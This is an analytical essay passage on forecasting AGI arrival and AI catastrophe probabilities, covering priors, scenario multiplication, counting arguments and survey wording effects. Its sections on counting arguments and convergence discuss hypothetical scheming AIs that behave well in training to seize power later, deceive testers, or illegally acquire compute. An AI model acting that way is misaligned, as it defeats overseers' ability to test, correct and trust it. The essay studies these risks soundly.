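The first-trial probabilities 1/2 and 1/300 differ by a factor of 150, but after seventy years of failure the updated probabilities differ by a factor of only about five. The same failures do very little to bring 1/300 and 1/3000 together, because someone who started at 1/300 already gave seventy years of failure an 81% chance. A long record of failure can therefore correct a forecaster who expected AGI quickly, but it gives little basis for choosing between a wait of centuries and one of millennia.

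Another setting controls how firmly the forecaster holds the initial view. Epoch AI gives the example of someone who starts with a probability of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With the standard setting, their estimate falls to 1/200, but if they held the initial view ten times as firmly, it would fall only to 1/110.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to find a sensible value of f. He considered the most relevant to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A list of 11 successes in this class had a median completion time of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures, and the class supported values of f from 1/3000 to 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society have been much rarer. Davidson assumed there had been two in all of history, which gave an upper limit of 1/130 for f.

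The third class was a check on the method. Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and a high f for each would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade, so Davidson set another upper limit at 1/100. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in a given year, though Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and chose 1/300, from a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

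A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of the Epoch AI explainer on the forum LessWrong, objects that "first trial" has no clear meaning, so the whole prior is useless. That seems too harsh, because a forecaster can choose f by asking how long the project should take, which is a sensible question even if the answer may be a guess. With f at 1/300, for example, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years.

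Calendar years are also an odd way to measure effort when research is growing quickly. Davidson tried defining a trial instead as a percentage increase in research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Davidson weighed these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and settled on 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

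Events since 2021 have made parts of this calculation outdated. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems in a matter of weeks (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the agents attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, 4,000 open problems would yield about 24 solutions annually, so 372 would take almost 16 years. That rate was based on the work of human mathematicians, so it is no longer a good guide now that AI agents also solve these problems.

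The calendar-year formula ignores such progress, because its only input each year is whether AGI has arrived. Someone who started at 1/300 would have lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 at the end of 2026, even though AI systems improved enormously in that period. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021, but expected it to make near-term forecasts too high, because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. By 2026, it is more plausible that it makes them too low. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, compared with Davidson's 20%, though the survey used a somewhat less demanding definition of AGI.

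### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Forecasters can also split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the method, includes a survey in which 42 people estimated probabilities for a similar series of steps. They assumed that AGI had already arrived, so their answers apply only to what happens after that.

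| Step, given AGI and all earlier steps | Average answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 71% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44% |
| The AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 38% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 21% |
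| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 19% |

When the survey asked for the chance of the whole catastrophe directly, the average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the six steps. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave 39.1% directly and 29.6% in steps.

The number of steps can change the estimate much more than that. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to anything that sounds likely. Six such steps toward a bad outcome multiply to 26%. If someone splits each step in two and the forecaster gives 80% to every half, the product falls to 7%. A consistent forecaster would have given each half about 89%, but few people adjust that carefully. The estimate rises if the forecaster instead lists the steps to a good outcome. If a good outcome needs six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of a bad outcome is 74%.

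Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also mislead when the steps share a cause. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. The most likely mistake, titotal thinks, was to ignore the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has probably shown some strength that will help in the later ones.

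The table below shows how much this can matter. In every row, a forecaster judging any of the six steps on its own would give it 50%.

| What is true of the six steps | Average chance that all six happen | Typical (median) chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a chance of exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Each has a chance of either 90% or 10%, independently | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| All six have a chance of 90%, or all six have 10% | 27% | Either 53% or 0.0001% |

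The bottom row is like Trump's nomination, where one hidden fact (whether the candidate is strong) affects every stage. AI scenarios may also have such hidden facts. If controlling advanced AI is very hard, unsafe systems are more likely both to reach the public and to do great damage once they do.

The middle row helps to explain a surprising result in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay treats each step's probability as a range of possible values, a method first devised to estimate the number of alien civilisations. Its headline risk is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. One low value is enough to make the whole product low, so most combinations of values give a small risk.

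However, a person who has to bet or buy insurance needs the average over all the combinations, because the few with a high risk count too. When the uncertainties are independent, that average is simply the product of the averages, which is still 18.7%. The lower figure describes a typical combination of answers. It gives someone who accepts the survey's average answers no reason to bet as if the risk were 1.6%. (Whether anyone should accept the averages of 42 volunteers is another matter.)

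### Are these numbers fit for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the original version of an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor updated in 2026, argues that governments should ignore all estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a trusted model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for AI.

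They say that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Different reference classes give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, which supports the view that past cases can't give a precise number. But past cases can still be weak evidence. Anyone who argues that intelligent agents in general tend to displace weaker ones is also making a claim about animals, and the history of apes is some evidence against that claim.

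Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid risk as their example of a trusted model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent model. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

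When past technologies don't provide a starting probability, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. In their written explanations, participants speculated about what AI might do and used hardly any quantitative models.

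A track record wouldn't show who was right about such small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart by Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more harshly, but a judge using it would still need about a hundred million.

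They object partly on democratic grounds. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people it burdens, and a forecaster's guess of 10% is a poor one. They don't object to extinction forecasts as research or for private decisions. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where outcomes become known often enough to reveal forecasters' skill, as long as the question is clearly defined.

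Defenders of extinction forecasts have replied that people make claims about the future with or without numbers. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, whereas with numbers, readers can see how far apart two people are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probability without a number. But numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled the experts by describing her P(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

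The defenders also value seeing how forecasts change. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Commentators in the same weeks were giving unqualified answers that contradicted each other. A public series of forecasts lets readers see which news changed forecasters' minds, and puts the forecasters' reputations at stake.

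This is a good argument for forecasting wars and AI milestones. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened, and the tournament found almost no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The main reason to write down a P(doom) is therefore to make reasoning clearer. If two people each estimate the probability of a major AI-enabled cyberattack and how much one would change their P(doom), they can find out where they disagree long before anyone knows who was right.

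### Bounds and visible assumptions

These methods can show what someone would have to believe to hold a very high or very low probability, but none of them yields a probability that readers should adopt as it stands.

In Davidson's calendar-year version, a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 0.3% needs a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. That means thinking in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within three thousand years. Seventy years of failure alone don't justify the 0.3%, so the forecaster would have to defend that view or point to evidence that the formula leaves out, such as the limits of current AI systems.

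History also counts against some pessimistic claims. If each of nine kinds of threatening technology had carried a 40% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all nine would be about 1%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against the view that frightening inventions usually kill everyone, although people can only look back on a record of survival, whatever the odds were. It is much weaker evidence against the view that AGI is unlike every earlier invention, but people who hold that view can't rely on comparisons with other technologies and need other support for a high probability.

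Freitas-Groff responds similarly to the complaint that each side of an argument just cites its favourite reference classes, pointing out that one can at least see which class a given number depends on. A forecaster has to treat humans as the only relevant newcomer, leaving out the other apes, to get a prior of 20% or more from the history of animals, and has to treat AGI as a hazard like an asteroid or a supernova to get 0.005%. Evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals against human wishes could settle that disagreement, whereas more fossils or better telescopes would not.

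## Whether optimists and pessimists are equally justified

Not knowing how advanced AI will turn out gives no more support to an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% than to a pessimist who puts it at 50%. People on both sides have still argued from ignorance. Some pessimists say that most of the goals an AI could have would be bad for humans, so we should expect a bad outcome. Some optimists say that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, so nobody should give much weight to any particular disaster. Each argument depends on an extra assumption about AI, and evidence can make one assumption more credible than the other.

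### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. As Carlsmith explains, an AI that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal (paperclips, staples, happiness), because it would collect coins only to protect that goal until it had more power. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours non-schemers.

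That conclusion treats training as a random draw, but Carlsmith doubts that it is one. People manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network in many small steps that each improve its score. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up, and that each step can rule out half the remaining goals. A hundred steps of selection against schemers would then cancel their numerical advantage. Carlsmith understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

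Probabilities also depend on what you count. If you know only that Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, spreading probability evenly over restaurants makes Chinese food a good guess, but spreading it evenly over cuisines gives a different answer. Bob may prefer Mexican food, in which case the number of restaurants hardly matters.

Carlsmith therefore relies on a weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

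### The evidence from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody of the argument. A neural network overfits when it fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to follow a fairly specific rule, while one that overfits can do anything on new examples. More possible networks overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

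In one example, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 problems right has about 430 million digits, and almost none of those functions would get even half of the other problems right. The network still generalised. Larger networks can express more of the functions that fail on new problems, but they usually generalise better than small ones.

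Real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. On a task where guessing gets 50%, these networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many of the bad networks were nearby in the space of possible settings.

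This is strong evidence against treating training as a uniform draw, but much weaker evidence about schemers. Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob, whose town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, yet Bob recently played golf. Counting venues would have led you to expect a trip to the cinema, but learning about the golf still wouldn't make you confident that he avoided Chinese food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had tested it.

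To use the overfitting result as evidence against scheming, someone has to identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. This is difficult because a schemer, unlike an overfitted network, would also do well on new test questions. It has the same reason to look good on them, and it would misbehave only when it expected to get away with it. Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it spots a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. If that tendency holds in very capable systems, it is a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on any view about counting.

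They also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. A hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that searching harder wouldn't make it blackmail the hospital's management. It would be more likely to find a silly plan that fools its own scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see goals as descriptions that people apply to patterns of behaviour, so they think predictions should start from the behaviour in the training data. Carlsmith answers that people really do buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and that sufficiently capable AIs could have goals in the same sense.

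### Newer versions of the counting argument

Carlsmith's opponents and defenders have since moved closer together. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 essay, compares a list of possible goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps, and the share of "friendly" goals likewise depends on how someone lays out the possibilities. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives a biological example. Nearly all possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, but evolution selected for legs, so intelligent animals with legs are common.

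The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the less the count has to do with how developers train AI. One defender of counting arguments put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, adding that this was the first number that came to mind. The same person thought that training on human text might raise the chance to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. On these figures, the final probability depends almost entirely on how well training works.

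Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Are you just pessimistic?* that you can't predict the future by weighing the number of hopeful stories against the number of gloomy ones. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which exactly eight whales are alive in two hundred years, all of them purple. The prediction would still be absurd, because it is so specific that it won't come true unless something powerful steers towards it. Yudkowsky and Soares think good outcomes from superintelligent AI are similarly specific.

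Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that pessimists use the same counting argument as creationists who calculate that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Neither evolution nor AI development draws at random from everything possible. Developers start from human data and from earlier systems whose behaviour they can study.

Nobody is trying to bring about the eight purple whales in the example, but many people are trying to make AI that is good for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, but they also argue that current methods give developers very little ability to choose which outcomes an AI pursues. The disagreement depends on whether this engineering claim is true. If it is, the small share of good outcomes matters a great deal. If it's false, the number of possible minds is no more alarming than the number of ways to arrange car parts, because developers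 can choose among them as carmakers do.

Even a reliable count of unfriendly goals wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that researchers usually call an AI misaligned if its goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable. An AI that flatters its users meets that definition, but one that takes power from humanity would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes mathematical models in which catastrophe remains possible under a wide class of safety tests. It gives no probability, because that would require a prior over the values an AI might learn, and a simplicity prior again depends on the choice of programming language.

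### "Nobody can predict it"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from our ignorance of the future. He argues that nobody in the early days of the printing press or fossil fuels had much idea what changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

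In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Suppose an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or colonise Venus. The risk that they kill everyone isn't 1% just because it is one of a hundred possibilities someone can list. Arguing for safety from a long list of harmless outcomes is the reverse of the pessimists' counting argument, which starts from a long list of hostile goals.

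Alexander considers whether Cowen might instead be relying on humanity's survival of earlier inventions. He answers with a different reference class, the roughly one dozen times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a replacement rate near 100%.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has the same weakness as Cowen's. Alexander would give 50% to any statement about which we know nothing, but equal probabilities always depend on how the possibilities are divided. His 33% for extinction from AI comes from reasoning about AI, and it needs as much support from that reasoning as a lower number would.

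Cowen has a better argument than the one about ignorance. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people who reason about the future from scratch will talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to treat a persuasive story of doom as weak evidence. If clever people would produce such a story 90% of the time when AI was going to cause a catastrophe and 60% of the time when it wasn't, hearing one would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That would raise a 1% probability of catastrophe to about 1.5%, and a 50% probability to 60%. The argument gives an optimist a reason not to abandon a low prior because of such a story, but it doesn't give a pessimist any reason to adopt one.

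Much of Cowen's essay is also about what to do, which is a separate question from how likely catastrophe is. Cowen thinks that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, that international cooperation isn't available, and that AI offers immense benefits. Someone could accept all of that and still put the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

Others argue for optimism from base rates. One commenter on an essay about AI risk observed that nearly all technologies made for profit turn out between acceptable and very good, with rare exceptions such as leaded petrol, and that companies have a strong incentive to make AI useful. This is a reasonable starting point if AI is like other products. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and proposes that any estimate of existential risk from technology should start from zero, because humanity has never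 gone extinct. A prior of exactly zero can't be right, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate.

### Default success and default failure

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco (2023) explains that the same uncertainty can reassure one person and alarm another, depending on whether they think success or failure is the default. Success is the default in modern aviation, where a crash usually takes several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a communication problem and a pilot who skips a checklist. But a new computer program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug reveals another that would have crashed it anyway.

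A passenger who doesn't understand aircraft can relax, but a company whose security engineers don't understand their own system should worry, because attackers will look for whatever the engineers missed. Langosco thinks failure is the default when people try something for the first time or face a competent adversary, and AGI may involve both. If so, the unpredictability of AI is bad news, and optimists should give specific reasons for their view, such as a plausible way for governments to delay AGI until researchers know how to control it.

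The commenter titotal defended the optimists' use of uncertainty by arguing that doom requires a chain of events: people build such AI, it rebels, it wins, and it then kills or enslaves everyone. A 90% chance of the whole chain requires about 97% confidence in each step, given the ones before it. Langosco accepted this arithmetic but thought humans would almost certainly lose to a rebellious AI far more capable than they are, while titotal found all the proposed takeover scenarios implausible, at least in the near future.

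A forecaster's model of AI could also be wrong altogether. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, in an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, note that an expert's calculation really gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To get an overall probability, the expert also needs a fallback for the case where it isn't:

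P(catastrophe) = P(model sound) × model's probability + P(model unsound) × fallback probability

Suppose forecasters think their models have a 50% chance of being sound.

| Probability according to the model | Overall, with a fallback of 1% | Overall, with a fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 25% |

Doubting one's model moves one's estimate towards the fallback probability, whether that is higher or lower. An optimist who tells a pessimist to be humbler is usually assuming a low fallback. If the fallback were 50%, the same humility would raise the optimist's own estimate. Langosco sketches how a pessimist might go from 99% within a model to 90% overall, but the reduction comes from specific good surprises, such as faster progress in safety research or stricter regulation.

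### Burden of proof

People often say that those who predict something extraordinary have the burden of proof. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky restates this in terms of priors. We doubt a founder who says their start-up will be the next Google because there are huge numbers of start-ups and hardly any become that successful. Calling a claim "too wild" usually means that some simple way of looking at it gives it a very low prior. The burden of proof is then the likelihood ratio needed to get from that prior to the claim.

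Karnofsky applied this to a claim closer to an arrival question, that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important one in history. If humanity has tens of millions of centuries ahead, a given century starts with less than 1 chance in 10 million, and reaching 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million. But Karnofsky thinks a prior of about 1 in 1,000 is reasonable, because we live unusually early in that future and in a period of exceptional growth. Reaching 15% from there requires a ratio of about 180, which is still demanding but which an ordinary body of evidence could provide.

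For outcome questions, each side can place the burden of proof on the other. A pessimist needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to move an optimist from 1% to 50%, and the optimist needs a ratio of 1/99 to move the pessimist the other way. Langosco argues that once someone's reasoning has taken them from a prior near zero to 30%, moving to 90% doesn't require much more trust in that reasoning. The arithmetic only partly supports this. From a prior of 1 in 10,000, reaching 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 4,300, while reaching 90% takes about 90,000, which is 21 times as large.

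The burden of proof also affects how people report what they don't know. Economists use "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for situations in which people "cannot assign probabilities to imaginable outcomes" (*Knightian Uncertainty*). In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term more loosely, for gaps in a person's understanding that the person can't account for directly. Ngo's example is someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. They would list every science they could think of and miss computer science.

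Ngo suggests that an honest answer about AI might have three parts: X% yes, Y% no and Z% unknown. People tend to add the unknown part to the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. Suppose two people have the same view of AI, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance that things go well, and 50% that they can't assign to either. The one who thinks pessimists have the burden of proof will report a P(doom) of 30%, and the one who thinks optimists have it will report 80%.

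Some people report the probability their model implies without adjusting it for unknowns, which causes further confusion. When a pessimist puts the risk at 90%, a listener may hear a claim to predict the future with superhuman skill and stop listening. Ngo, who has debated Yudkowsky at length, recommends describing the model instead: "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." Listeners can dispute that claim regardless of how they think unknowns should affect the probability.

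### Two priors and the same evidence

Suppose an optimist initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, a pessimist puts it at 50%, and they agree on what each new piece of evidence means.

| Likelihood ratio both accept | Optimist, from 1% | Pessimist, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

If an optimist and a pessimist see the same alarming evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10, the gap between their probabilities grows from 49 to 82 percentage points. Much stronger evidence brings their probabilities together, since both end up close to certainty. A modest amount of shared evidence can therefore make a disagreement look worse before a large amount settles it.

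The pessimist's odds are 99 times the optimist's in every row, because a shared likelihood ratio multiplies both by the same number. The gap can widen if they disagree about the ratio. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in widely used software. The pessimist thinks this shows that AI is becoming dangerous faster than people can control it, and doubles the odds of catastrophe. The optimist thinks it is a warning that will push governments to act in time, and halves them. After five such events, the pessimist is at 97% and the optimist is at 0.03%. Even if both had started at 50%, they would be at 97% and 3%.

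### Whether reasonable people must converge

The security-flaw example comes from *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay with a general theory of such disagreements. In the essay, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value given the available evidence. The probability that a particular asteroid hits Earth is canonical because astronomers agree on how orbits work, and each new observation narrows the range of plausible values for everyone, whatever they believed at first.

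The essay argues that there is no canonical probability that AI destroys humanity, because current data fits both a theory in which AI ends in disaster and one in which it doesn't. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally probable under both theories, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Simplicity doesn't settle the question either, since disaster may be a simple prediction in one framework and a convoluted one in another. When evidence does seem to matter, optimists and pessimists may interpret it in opposite ways, and the gap between them fluctuates instead of shrinking.

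The optimist and the pessimist can be slow to agree even when most of the evidence brings them closer. They start with odds that differ by a factor of 99. Suppose each disputed piece of evidence either halves or doubles that factor, so that agreement takes about seven more halvings than doublings. If 60% of the pieces halve it, the two sides need about 35 pieces on average to agree. If 51% do, they need about 350. If only 40% do, there is roughly a 94% chance that they never agree.

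One critic replied by describing intelligent aliens whose planet has never suffered a meteor strike, and who now see a moon-sized rock heading straight for it. They can use physics to work out what will happen. The critic argued that, for AI, everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics is already more than enough for an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience to overcome any prior. People who debate AI doom argue about these same subjects. The author answered that the aliens agree on how meteors work, while people dispute the mechanism for AI. Even an ideal reasoner needs data that distinguishes the theories, and more computing power won't supply it.

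The essay shows that if two theories predict everything observed so far equally well, observation can't tell us which is right. It doesn't show that theories of AI risk meet this condition. It claims, for instance, that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't make the priors irrelevant. But if advanced AI carried a steady 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 0.004%, so a safe millennium would all but rule out such a risk. The claim holds only for theories in which the danger stays hidden until AI crosses some threshold. Some pessimists hold such theories, because a scheming AI would behave well until it was strong enough. Even they tend to expect earlier signs, such as AI systems that deceive the people testing them.

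The critic's reply that an ideal reasoner could settle the question in principle is little help to people who can't simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence. They can instead follow the essay's suggestion and agree in advance on observable events that should move both sides in the same direction. The essay's example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources without human help. Both sides would have to commit beforehand to treating that as bad news, because otherwise the optimist could later call it a useful warning.

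### When one side is better justified

Optimists and pessimists are equally justified when their probabilities come from how they choose to divide up the possible outcomes or from an appeal to the unknown. Estimates of 1% and 50% are then both coherent, and neither side can demand that the other change its estimate. For example, counting hostile goals to defend 50% is no better an argument than counting harmless scenarios to defend 1%.

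Optimists and pessimists are no longer equally justified when one side has evidence whose meaning the other accepts. The results on overfitting are a small example. They refute a pessimistic argument that treats training as a random draw, and a pessimist has no good way to read them as bad news. If researchers repeatedly found that AIs which passed every safety test were secretly working towards other goals, that would bear on the outcome question and count heavily against optimists who trust those tests. Faster progress in capabilities mostly bears on the arrival question, and a pessimist can't treat it as evidence of bad outcomes without also arguing that control will lag behind.

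Extreme probabilities are harder to justify than moderate ones, for pessimists and optimists alike. A pessimist who starts from a 50% prior for a bad outcome needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99%, and one who starts from 1% needs a ratio of about 9,800. An optimist who starts from 50% needs a ratio of about 1 in 1,000 to reach 0.1%. An optimist who starts from 1% needs only about 1 in 10, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior, which must be justified separately.

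Even if optimists and pessimists are equally justified, some policies make more sense than others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. At 1%, the case depends more on the cost. A $400 million measure that would prevent an AI disaster causing $50 billion of damage is worth buying at either probability, so the optimist and the pessimist can agree to pay for it without settling who is right.

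## Experiments on how question format changes probability estimates

The probability people give an event depends partly on how the question is worded and which options it lists. Their answers tend to drift towards equal probabilities for the outcomes the question brings to mind, which psychologists call partition dependence. The answers therefore depend on how the outcomes are divided, as they would under the principle of indifference, though few people mean to apply it. The results of a survey about AI thus depend on how its questions were written as well as on what respondents believe.

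### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two questions about the same event, Sunday being the hottest day of next week. The first asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/2. The second asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an equal share of 1/7.

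On three questions of this type, 49% of the people who saw the longer-list wording answered with its equal share (1/7 for the weather question), compared with 19% of those who saw the yes-or-no wording. A further experiment tested whether the longer-list wording simply makes events sound rare. People estimated the probability that the hottest day would fall on a weekday, for which the equal share is 5/7 with the list of days and 1/2 with the yes-or-no wording. The average answer was 72% with the list and 61% with the yes-or-no wording.

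These experiments were small, with 94 people in the first and 42 in the second. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of them with 603 Americans. The effect size in the last column is the gap between the two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, longer-list wording | Equal share on the longer list | Effect size |
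|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team league | 20% | 15% | 14% | 0.15 |
| IBM's share price rises the most among 30 large companies | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.08 |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% | 0.48 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs that 100 people want | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |

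The effect was weaker than in 2003, when it was about 0.55 for the first three questions together, 0.87 for the weekday question and 0.47 for the job question. The league result was borderline, and the IBM result could easily be due to chance.

The job question most resembles an AI forecast because people had some evidence. They read part of a recommendation letter that called the applicant bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways, and they knew that only one applicant in ten would get an offer. The question's wording still moved the median estimate by 20 percentage points.

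Choices about money were less sensitive to the wording. People could take $10 for certain, or $50 if IBM's shares rose more than any other company's that day. In a similar experiment in 2003, 23% took the gamble with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other. Ding and Feldman found no real difference (21% and 24%), but their participants could not win the money.

The usual explanation is that people start by assigning equal probability to each option they are given, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, tested this in five studies and found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject. Even leading experts in decision analysis, the field that advises others on how to elicit probabilities, showed it. AI researchers' knowledge of AI may not reduce the bias much when they estimate its long-run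 effects on humanity, because nobody has much experience with those.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the list of options also affects the answers of untrained people when they give upper and lower probabilities instead of a single number. This happens even though a range allows a person who knows nothing to answer "0 to 100%".

### The same pull in market prices

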